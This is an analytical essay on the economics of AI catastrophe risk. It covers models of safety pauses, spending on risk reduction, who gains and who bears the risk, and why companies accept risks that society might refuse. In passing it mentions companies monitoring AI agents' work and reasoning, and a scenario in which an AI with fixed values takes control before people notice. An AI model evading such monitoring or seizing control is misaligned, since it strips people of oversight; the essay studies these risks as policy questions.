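### What extra time for safety research could achieve

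Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how much delaying AI might protect against catastrophe. In his model, a leading AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. A regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe from each of three such companies below about 1.6% a month. The regulator also wants to delay AI by no more than 12 months, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

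Gan's full-speed case is the AI Futures Project's takeoff scenario, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe. It takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. In Gan's alternative, the company spends the first 12 months using all its computing power for safety research, then follows the same development path a year later. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the company can use the rest for more safety research.

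| Strategy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of five-year service value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| 12 months of safety research first | 69% of the assumed level | 8% | 13% |
| 12 months of safety research first | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research first, then more for customers | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

The loss is only 13%, even though customers would get nothing for 30 months, because Gan expects AI services to improve so quickly that the first two years account for only about 7% of their value over five years. A shop that depended on AI to stay open might close before the more valuable later years.

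Gan doesn't reduce the value of the services to account for the chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe ended the services, the full-speed strategy would have a 25% chance of delivering their full value, and the 12-month strategy would have a 92% chance of delivering 87% of it. Ignoring any services delivered before the catastrophe, the expected value would be about 25% of the full value at full speed and 80% with the 12-month strategy. On these assumptions, customers themselves would be better off waiting.

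All these results rest on the assumption that each month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later danger. Gan chose this figure so that his model would match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a certain set of safety rules could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The results therefore depend on that judgement and are not evidence for it.

If safety research is much less productive, no strategy can meet both of the regulator's goals. Without safety research, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving would take 2.9 months if they used all the computing power, or about 17 months in total. If they were half as productive, they would need 34 months, but the 12-month limit on delay leaves only 30 months.

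The strategy also relies on early safety research remaining useful for much more capable systems. If half of that knowledge became useless as systems advanced, a year of research followed by the same development path would not keep the risk below the limit, even if research were as productive as Gan assumes.

This affects when a pause is most useful. With Gan's original assumptions, a 12-month pause works best at the very start, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If half of the early knowledge became useless and safety research tripled in productivity as AI improved, the company should instead wait about nine months before pausing, which would bring the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Bostrom's preference for a late pause depends on similar gains from studying more capable systems. But in Gan's main scenario, a pause in the last month or so would do more harm than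 good, because the existing system would already be very dangerous to run.

A monthly limit on risk can still allow a high total risk. If all three companies stayed exactly at the limit for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. In Gan's strategies, the risk stays well below the limit for most of that time. Even so, an 8% risk is above the 4.9% maximum in Jones's one-time gamble with 10% growth and a γ of 2, while a 2% risk is below it. Whether a year's delay would make AI acceptable could therefore depend on how productive safety research is.

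### The irreversible costs of delay

A society can end a pause in AI development whenever it likes, but the delay can still do irreversible harm. About 62 million people die each year, and a cure that arrives next year can't help those who die this year. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The number of lives lost by delaying AI depends on how many deaths it would prevent. If it would prevent all of them from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would result in 62 million more deaths. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of about 0.08 points would be enough. These figures count only people alive today, so including future generations would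 strengthen the case for waiting.

Other dangers continue during a delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk builds up over time, like the chance of an asteroid strike. A step risk comes from a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. If that superintelligence would protect humanity from asteroids, wars and pandemics, delaying it would leave people exposed to them for longer.

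Suppose launching AI today carries a 5% risk of extinction, a year of research would reduce that to 4.9%, and other dangers carry a 0.2% risk each year. Humanity's chance of survival would be 95% if AI launched today but 94.9% if it launched a year later. If research could instead cut the risk from AI to 4%, waiting would raise the chance of survival to 95.8%.

The best time to launch superintelligence therefore depends on how large the other dangers are. In Binder's example, where the other dangers carry a 0.1% risk each year, society should launch once the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9%. If the other dangers were ten times as large, it should launch at about 8.7%. If they would never go away without superintelligence, society should eventually launch however dangerous AI remained, because humanity would otherwise be certain to die out. But people might find other ways to prevent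 wars and pandemics, and then that conclusion would not follow.

### When going faster is safer

AI can pose both a state risk, because a dangerous system could cause a catastrophe in any month it is running, and a step risk, because each more capable system might behave unexpectedly. If a company develops AI more slowly but makes no progress on safety, it takes the same steps and spends longer exposed to the systems it already has. Gan attributes this way of accounting for risk to the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner.

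Suppose the steps to advanced AI carry a combined 3% risk of catastrophe, and each month before AI is finished and secure adds another 0.05%. The total risk would be about 3.6% if the work took one year and about 4.8% if it took three, so the faster route would be safer if the steps were equally risky at either pace. But a company that had three times as long might make fewer mistakes. If that cut the risk from the steps to 1%, the total risk of the slower route would fall to 2.8%.

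In Gan's main scenario, a rule limiting how much computing power a company could use to make AI more capable would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing. This is a good objection to slowing AI without a plan for the extra time, but unless safety research is almost worthless, it is a poor objection to proposals like Amodei's, which would use the time for that research.

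In this scenario, a pause could make AI safer even if researchers learned nothing during it. Computing power would keep growing during a 12-month pause at the start, so the company could then move faster through the later stages, when its systems were most dangerous. Such a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that began after about month 13 would increase the risk, because the company would be keeping a more dangerous system while it waited.

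This benefit of catching up depends on the assumption that a step is equally dangerous however quickly a company takes it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, rushing to catch up could increase the risk. That seems likely for AI, since people in a hurry have less time to test a new system before building the next one.

Aschenbrenner had earlier argued more broadly that faster economic growth could reduce existential risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in his 2020 model, a larger economy creates more danger each year, but people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer. The risk rises at first, then falls as society spends more on protection. Faster growth makes some years more dangerous, but it can reduce the total risk by getting humanity through the dangerous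 period sooner.

Suppose people would pay to remove the danger once they were seven times as rich as today, and that until then the risk averaged 0.1% a year. At 2% growth, that would take about 98 years, and the total risk would be 9.3%. At 10% growth, it would take about 20 years, and the total risk would be 2%.

This argument requires people to remain in charge so that they can choose to spend their wealth on safety. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI with fixed values might take control before anyone realised that higher consumption was increasing the risk. People might then be unable to change course, however rich the world became.

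It also leaves out the danger of whatever speeds up growth. In the example, if AI raised growth from 2% to 10% but carried a separate extinction risk of more than about 7.5%, humanity would be safer with slow growth. Hubinger's estimate is above that level, while the AI specialists' median of 3% is below it.

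## How much to spend on lowering the risk

A society could spend more on safety now, while companies go on building AI, instead of waiting until it has grown seven times richer. Treating the decision as a choice between proceeding and stopping leaves out this option.

A gamble can be better than stopping and still be a bad choice. The project in the previous section, with a 95% chance of gaining 100 and a 5% chance of losing 1,000, had an expected value of 45. If paying 5 would cut the chance of the loss to 3%, the expected value would rise to 62 (0.97 × 100 − 0.03 × 1,000 − 5). Going ahead without paying would still be better than cancelling, but the expected value would be 17 lower than it could have been. In the same way, a 3% extinction risk is below the 4.9% cutoff in Jones's one-time gamble with 10% growth and a γ of 2, but running that risk wouldn't be justified if a modest sum would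 have cut it to 2%.

### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He starts with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of people. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mainly by cutting back on economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high, so he suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile.

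Jones admits the comparison has limits. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work, he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. The 0.3% also seems to describe people who died despite the precautions, not the deaths the precautions prevented. People knew that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas nobody knows what would reduce the risk from AI by a similar amount.

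His main argument therefore uses a formula for the best share of income to spend, *s*:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × (value of remaining life, in years of consumption)

Here δ is the one-time risk of extinction, and η (eta) is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones chooses values he considers low, 1% for δ and 0.01 for η, so 1% more spending would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The $10 million value of a statistical life equals about 180 years of average consumption at $56,000 a year. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP, or roughly $500 billion in the United States.

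This is only a rough guide, because η and δ both change as spending rises. In Jones's full model, the danger arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of the risk. Spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Although spending achieves so little, he finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If people also cared about one future generation the size of today's population, the figure would be 29.5%.

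Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the value of life, the time available and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third, it was zero because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the best amount would fall to zero if the initial risk were 0.1% or if spending were five times less effective.

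### An error in the cost

The 15.8% figure is too high, even on Jones's assumptions, because the model includes the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $134,000 per American and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life.

In the ten-year case, counting the full cost has the same effect on the answer as making the risk ten times smaller. The table shows the best yearly spending under both methods. Jones published the 15.8% and 23.2% figures in the middle column, and the two below them come from applying his formula to higher risks.

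| Extinction risk without spending | Jones's method | Cost counted in all ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

Hubinger's 10% estimate would therefore still lead to 15.8%, while the AI specialists' 3% would lead to a much lower figure. The correction would also reduce the average in the simulations, where the danger arrives in five to twenty years. The 1.8% from the rough calculation is a total for the whole period, so over ten years it is 0.18% of GDP, or about $50 billion, a year.

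The answer of zero at a 1% risk depends on the assumption that spending a year's GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the danger. If money were ten times as effective, the best amount to spend at that risk would be about 2% of GDP a year, or nearly $600 billion.

### The case without future generations

Of these figures, only the 29.5% gives any weight to people not yet born. According to Jones, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argues that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify spending large sums to prevent an existential catastrophe even if it ignores future generations.

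A 1% risk of extinction costs Americans alone $34 trillion, so a government that applied its usual rules should be willing to pay up to $3.4 trillion to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. This calculation uses the value per life saved that the government already applies to road safety and air pollution, and it doesn't require a theory of population ethics.

In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify." If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending would pay for itself by preventing 10,000 expected deaths. That requires lowering the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.997%. The spending would have to be about two and a half times as effective as in Jones's baseline. That seems plausible for the first $100 billion, because researchers would presumably try the most promising ideas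 first, but it is still an assumption.

Even if AI safety spending passes a government's test, it may not be the best use of the money. Some charities can save a life in a poor country for around $5,000, about 2,000 times less than the $10 million at which US agencies value saving an American life. This is a strong objection for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible and expects safety spending to achieve little, but a weaker one to public spending, because the agencies already use the $10 million figure to decide how much to spend protecting Americans from other dangers.

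### What companies spend now

The clearest recent figure for safety spending comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-led research used about twice as much.

Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 6% for safety would be about $2.4 billion a year. The true figure for safety computing is probably lower, because some of the $10 billion paid for serving customers. Even if ten companies each spent $2.4 billion, the total would be less than a quarter of the $100 billion that Jones considers easy to justify.

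However, computing power is an incomplete measure of effort. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less of it than training a frontier model does, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. A forty-person team studying how models deceive users might cost more in salaries than in chips. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate to slow down, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

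OpenAI has reported that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The company announced more monitoring of its models' written reasoning, tighter security and more alignment research in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The 20% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%, because monitoring a model at work is different from researching how to build a safer one. It does show that a leading company will use substantially more computing power for safety when it sees an immediate danger.

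Past promises and proposals were more ambitious than 6%. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, recalls that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. That amount was fixed, while You finds that OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling every year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the amount three years later. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

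The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that six AI and chip companies made in September 2026. As Gan notes, it requires companies to monitor their models but sets no minimum amount of computing for safety research.

A minimum would be hard to enforce, because much research makes AI both safer and more capable. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, for instance, makes it less likely to cause an accident and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen would count any such work as capability research (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). They think thorough audits could limit errors in a company's accounts to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. But an error of that size would be as large as the entire share that Anthropic attributes to safety, an estimate that relied on staff labelling the work as best they could.

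The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the minimum share of computing they must devote to safety. A company that used that share to make its models more capable would then be giving its discoveries to competitors.

Charities also fund safety research, but this funding may not be secure. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major donors have much of their wealth invested in AI, so a crash in the value of AI companies could shrink safety budgets. A commenter on the draft thought this might matter less than it seems, since the money could also be less valuable if AI progress had stalled.

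### Whether more money would lower the risk

The weakest number in all these calculations is the effectiveness of spending, which Jones assumes and nobody has measured.

Researchers have rough formulas for how computing power affects AI progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses one that implies that doubling research computing, with the same amount of labour, speeds up progress by about 37%. People can compare such a formula with how quickly models improve on tests, but they can't do the same for safety, because nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe. The formula also implies that each extra chip adds less than the last when the number of researchers stays the same, and this is probably true of safety research too.

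Gan's new paper shows how much depends on this missing number. Like his work on risk ceilings, it starts from the AI Futures Project's scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe. It assumes that safety research gets 5% of a company's computing power. The table shows what happens if that share rises to 14.5% and customers get less.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk with a 5% share | Risk with a 14.5% share |
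|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the assumed level | 51.1% | 30.7% |
| As assumed | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Half | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| A quarter | 97.9% | 96.8% |

In Jones's notation, η is about 0.24 if research is as productive as Gan assumes, but only about 0.01 if it is a quarter as productive. The difference is large partly because the risk in the second case starts close to 100%, where it is hard to reduce. The assumed level again comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement, so the table doesn't show which row describes the real world.

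Returns also diminish in the model. Gan assumes that half of what researchers learn about safety comes from studying systems already in use, which needs no dedicated computing power. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Still, a society can decide whether to spend more than it does now without knowing η precisely. At $10 million per life, another $2.4 billion a year would pay for itself if it prevented 240 expected deaths in the United States, which requires lowering the chance of extinction by about one in 1.4 million. Someone could doubt that safety research is productive enough to justify 8% of GDP and still think it can achieve that much. The extra money would be wasted mainly if it had almost no effect, or if it did harm by making AI more capable.

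Some spending would be easy to test. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work for further checks each week, and the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers. The company could pay people to read about 500 a week instead and count the serious problems they found. This would show whether the existing checks were missing much, though not how far the risk of extinction had fallen.

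The effect of safety spending also depends on when it happens and what it replaces. In Gan's main scenario, doing more of the safety work early lowers the risk to 51%, compared with 58% for a constant share, with the same loss to customers, because early discoveries help protect every later system. Taking computing power from capability research rather than from customers would also slow AI development, which gives researchers more time but delays better services.

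Gan finds that slowing capability research is the cheaper choice if that research uses more than about 64% of a company's computing power. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes serving free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share for research alone could be below 64%. If the share is higher, Anthropic could fund more safety research by building stronger models more slowly, without taking anything more from its existing customers.

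## Who gains and who bears the risk

Extinction would kill everyone, including people who might not share in AI's gains. A cost-benefit total can be the same whether those gains go to a billion people or to a thousand. Economic models of AI risk mostly use one average person to represent everyone, so they can't be used to distinguish these cases.

### The Kaldor-Hicks test

Almost every large policy hurts somebody, and governments would do very little if every policy had to benefit everyone. Economists usually handle this with the Kaldor-Hicks test, versions of which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Suppose a new port would earn shipping companies $100 million and cost local fishermen $30 million. The port passes whether or not the companies pay the fishermen anything,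 because they could pay the full $30 million and still keep $70 million.

In practice, the winners rarely compensate the losers. Defenders of the test reply that a government makes thousands of decisions, so the fishermen who lose from the port will probably gain from a railway or a vaccine, and most people will end up ahead over a lifetime. This defence is reasonable for decisions about ports, but it fails for extinction, because no later policies would follow to make up for the loss.

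The dead can't be compensated, so any payment for a risk of death has to come in advance, like extra wages for dangerous work. At the US value of a statistical life, compensating every American for a 1% risk of extinction would cost $34 trillion, about 500 times Anthropic's recent annualized revenue. AI might still provide benefits worth that much if it greatly lengthened people's lives, but this would compensate only the people who lived longer.

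### Why poorer people might accept more risk

People with different incomes would demand very different amounts of compensation. In Jones's off-switch model, running the AI is worthwhile as long as *g*/δ, the growth it brings per unit of risk, exceeds *v*(*c*), the value of a year of life in years of consumption. When γ is 2 and average American consumption of $40,000 counts as 1,

*v*(*c*) = 7*c* − 1

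A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to an average person and 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much. If AI brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk (*g*/δ) is 5. That is above 2.5 but below 6, so the poorer person accepts the gamble and the average person refuses it.

| Yearly consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest yearly risk worth taking for 10% growth | Highest yearly risk worth taking for 2% growth |
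|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 4% | 0.8% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 1.7% | 0.33% |
| $80,000 | 13 | 0.77% | 0.15% |

This willingness depends on the poorer person sharing in the growth. If AI raised the economy's growth to 10% but this person's consumption grew by only 2% a year, their *g*/δ would fall to 1 and they would refuse too. To accept a 2% yearly risk, they need their own consumption to grow by more than 5% a year.

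With the same numbers, the Kaldor-Hicks test can give an odd result. Suppose AI runs for a year and both people's consumption rises permanently by 10%. The poorer person gains $2,000 a year and bears a risk valued at $1,000 (2% × 2.5 × $20,000), for a net gain of $1,000. The average person gains $4,000 but bears a risk valued at $4,800, for a net loss of $800. The gamble passes the test because the poorer person could pay the richer one $800 and still come out ahead.

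If the richer person's consumption rises by 15% and the poorer person's by 2%, the richer person gains a net $1,200 and the poorer one loses a net $600. The gamble passes again, whether or not the richer person pays the poorer one $600. If the risk were 1% instead of 2% and both people's consumption rose by 10%, both would be better off without any payment, so making AI safer can remove the need for compensation.

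Jones expects people in the poorest countries to be especially willing to gamble. That may be true, but his formula can't support it when γ is 2. He notes that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries. At one-fiftieth of American consumption, the formula gives a year of life a value of −0.86, which implies that dying would be better than living. The value reaches zero at about $5,700 a year, and billions of people live on less than that. Jones mentions a related problem that the economist Sherwin Rosen pointed out. A year of life should be worth at least that year's consumption, since a person has to be alive to consume.

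Even where the formula works, a poor person's willingness to take the risk is a weak reason to impose it. When someone takes a dangerous job to pay the rent, it shows that they badly need the money, but it doesn't show that dangerous work is the best way to provide it. A transfer of $2,000 a year from richer people would give the person on $20,000 the same rise in consumption without any risk of extinction.

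### Bostrom's argument for an earlier launch

Bostrom makes a similar argument about age and health as well as income. Many people think the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours launching superintelligence earlier, because the poor, the sick and the old have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of the sick and old will die if they wait for better odds.

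This priority is separate from the effect in Jones's formula, where an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Bostrom imagines a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so $100 would help them as much as it would help a poor person. A prioritarian would still give the money to the poor person.

Bostrom doesn't say how much earlier the launch should be, but his simplest timing model can give an idea. An 80-year-old American has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and a 50-year-old has roughly a 0.5% chance. If research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, the older person should want to launch when the risk falls to about 32%, and the younger one should want to wait until it reaches 4%. Starting from a risk of 50%, a planner who gave them equal weight would launch after about ten years. Giving the older person double weight would bring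 the launch forward to about seven and a half years and raise the risk at launch from 17% to 22%. (These figures ignore the way death rates rise as people age.)

People in rich countries have more years left to live, on average, than people in poor countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. Bostrom makes this point in reply to the objection that younger populations weaken the argument because young people can wait longer. The gap in remaining years is smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which is more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

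Bostrom's conclusion also depends on who counts as badly off. Giving priority to people with the fewest years left favours the old and an earlier launch, while giving priority to people who have lived the fewest years so far favours the young and a later one. Bostrom rejects the second measure using an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to the dose.

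Measuring by total lifespan treats those two patients equally, and Bostrom finds this approach more plausible. In rich countries it still tends to favour an earlier launch, because children can expect decades of medical progress that came too late for people now around 80. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the result unclear. His main exception is the view that a life is complete at about 70. Old people would then have little more to gain, while young people could lose most of a normal life, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view, which he attributes largely to the hardships of old age today.

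But a prioritarian could look at how people's lives turn out instead of at their prospects beforehand. If lives are judged by their length, the worst off are those who die as children. A failed launch would kill about two billion children under 15, whereas nearly six million die each year now. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of these annual deaths, a one-year delay would save children's lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.3 percentage points. The threshold for the population as a whole is 0.8 points. On this version of the view, priority for the worst off is a reason to wait longer.

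Bostrom also says that his paper, which is about timing, does not cover how people would divide the profits from superintelligence or whether the country that built it would benefit more than others. Yet his argument works only if the poor and sick receive the benefits. Suppose a successful launch gives 20 more years to a rich person who has 50 left, but only two more to a poor person who has 30 left. The rich person could accept a risk of up to about 29% (1 − 50/70), but the poor person only about 6% (1 − 30/32), so the poor person should oppose a launch with a 10% risk.

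New medicines have often reached poor countries late. Effective HIV treatment became available in rich countries in 1996, but a decade later most Africans who needed it still weren't receiving it. A superintelligence might make treatments cheap enough to prevent such delays, but that is a further assumption.

### Pay and profits

American workers are receiving a smaller share of the country's income than at any time on record. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This is likely to be the first year since records began in 1929 that they make up less than half. A narrower measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses, fell to its lowest level, 52.8%, in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor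 share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

Most of the decline in US workers' share of income came before generative AI. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the narrower measure was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so roughly two-thirds or more of the fall came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, names automation, globalisation and weaker unions as causes. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

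AI could still have contributed to the latest decline in labour's share of income without replacing anyone. When companies spend heavily on chips and computing, the sellers' profits rise, and that share can fall even if every worker keeps the same job at the same pay.

Workers' total pay can rise even if labour's share of national income falls. If AI doubled national income while labour's share fell to 30%, total pay would rise by about a fifth. But if AI added only 1% to GDP, as Acemoglu estimated, a fall of half a percentage point in labour's share would leave workers with none of the gain.

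### Jobs

The best evidence that AI is changing who gets hired is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no sign of widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no such gap.

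The gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them. Employment fell most where AI does people's tasks for them, and was flat or rising where it mainly helps people do their own tasks. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses a model that separates two effects. AI can make a whole firm more productive, which can lead it to hire more people, but it also changes which tasks are left for each kind of worker. A law firm might win more clients because of AI and still need fewer trainees to read documents.

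The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and accounted for interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of it had started before generative AI. It was also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They call their results early indicators, not proof that AI caused the gap.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a different job, and possibly be worse off, without being counted as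 unemployed.

Employers attributed 121,401 job cuts to AI in the first ten months of 2026, about 20% of all the cuts they announced, according to 方 (2026), in *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*. That is more than twice the total for 2025 but less than one in a thousand American jobs, and the October figure was only 1,265. Employers may also prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu cite, has accused companies of doing this.

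### Who owns the companies

The people who own AI companies will gain most if profits grow faster than pay. Anthropic sold only a small part of the company to the public. Most of the rest belongs to its founders, staff and earlier investors. Those investors include Amazon and Google, so anyone whose pension fund holds shares in either owns a tiny piece of Anthropic.

But few people own much through such funds. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the poorer half hold 2%, according to 方. If AI profits were divided the same way, an average household in the top tenth would receive more than 180 times as much as one in the poorer half. The actual split would probably be more unequal, because ordinary households hold much of their wealth in their homes, not in shares.

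Differences between countries could be even larger. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, observes that a few companies in the United States and China could supply the whole world, because customers anywhere can use AI over the internet. In a scenario he presents as extreme and unlikely, these companies absorb much of the world economy and become able to harm another country by cutting off its access to AI. This scenario depends on competitors being unable to catch up cheaply. If they can, poorer countries might get excellent AI at low prices without building any. Amodei's hope that their economies could grow by 20% a year depends on roughly this kind of access.

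### What sharing the gains would require

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, thinks who gains from AI depends largely on competition between AI companies. AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" that helps small businesses, or a few winning companies could keep most of the gains, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Carvalho likewise sees competition policy as a critical tool. Barr also wants governments and employers to prepare for disruption by training workers and creating new jobs.

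Competition between AI companies lowers prices for customers, but lower prices do little for someone who has lost their job to AI. Competition can also make it harder for a company to slow down for safety. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would reach people who lose their jobs. Governments could also hold shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends, much as Alaska pays its residents from a fund built on oil revenue.

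Jones's formula gives a rough idea of how large the payments would have to be. If AI carries a 2% yearly risk and raises the consumption of a person on $20,000 by only 2%, that person needs at least another $600 a year, permanently, for each year that AI runs. If this applied to half of all Americans, about 170 million people, the payments would cost about $100 billion a year after the first year of AI. After ten years they would cost at least $1 trillion a year, or 3% of today's GDP. An economy growing by 10% a year could easily afford that. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need about $2.6 trillion to cover even the first year's payments. Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion when its shares began trading.

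It is less certain whether the winners would agree to pay. Carvalho argues that industrial countries built welfare states to prevent revolution, when factories and armies needed many people. If AI and robots could do that work, he thinks, the rich and powerful would have no incentive to support a basic income. Retired people are a good counterexample. They don't work, yet they receive generous pensions in most rich democracies, partly because they vote. But Carvalho fears that democracy would weaken too. If he is right, a promise to share the gains later is worth much less to people than a law passed or shares granted while employers still need them.

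A scheme limited to the United States would also leave out about 96% of the people at risk. Paying everyone else in the world $600 a year would cost about $4.6 trillion, or 14% of American GDP. Poorer people might accept less, but only because they have less. Other governments could tax what AI companies sell in their countries, but not most of the companies' profits or shares.

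## Why companies accept risks that society might refuse

If AI killed everyone, the owners of AI companies would die too, but they would collect the profits if all went well. A gamble can therefore be good for a company but bad for the public, so investors' willingness to fund frontier AI doesn't prove that it is worth the risk.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could build a more powerful AI. Success would add $2 trillion to its value, but there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States and wipe out the company. Its expected gain is

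0.95 × $2 trillion − 0.05 × $1 trillion = $1.85 trillion

A 1% risk of killing every American is an expected loss of $34 trillion, so a 5% risk is an expected loss of $170 trillion, about 92 times the company's expected gain. If the company considered only its own money, it should take the gamble at any risk below about 67%. If society gained only the $2 trillion, it should refuse any risk above about 0.06%.

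Society would probably gain much more than that. Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created. If the same held for AI, success would be worth $91 trillion to society and the cutoff would rise to 2.6%, so the gamble would be worth taking at a 1% risk but not at 5%. Nordhaus's figure is an average for ordinary innovations and may not apply to AI. But it shows that private incentives can lead to too little investment as well as too much risk, since a company that keeps a small share of the benefits may not invest enough in safe AI.

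The people in charge ought to be deterred by the prospect of their own deaths. In Jones's formula with a γ of 2, someone who consumes $40 million a year is so close to the ceiling on utility that no amount of extra wealth would justify a risk above about one in 7,000. Greed alone therefore doesn't explain well why billionaires build something they think might kill them. They may care about power or a place in history, or think their own company can keep the risk low. They may also believe they will face the danger whether or not they take part. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, gave commercial pressure as one reason companies continue, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

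### Damages, insurance and audits

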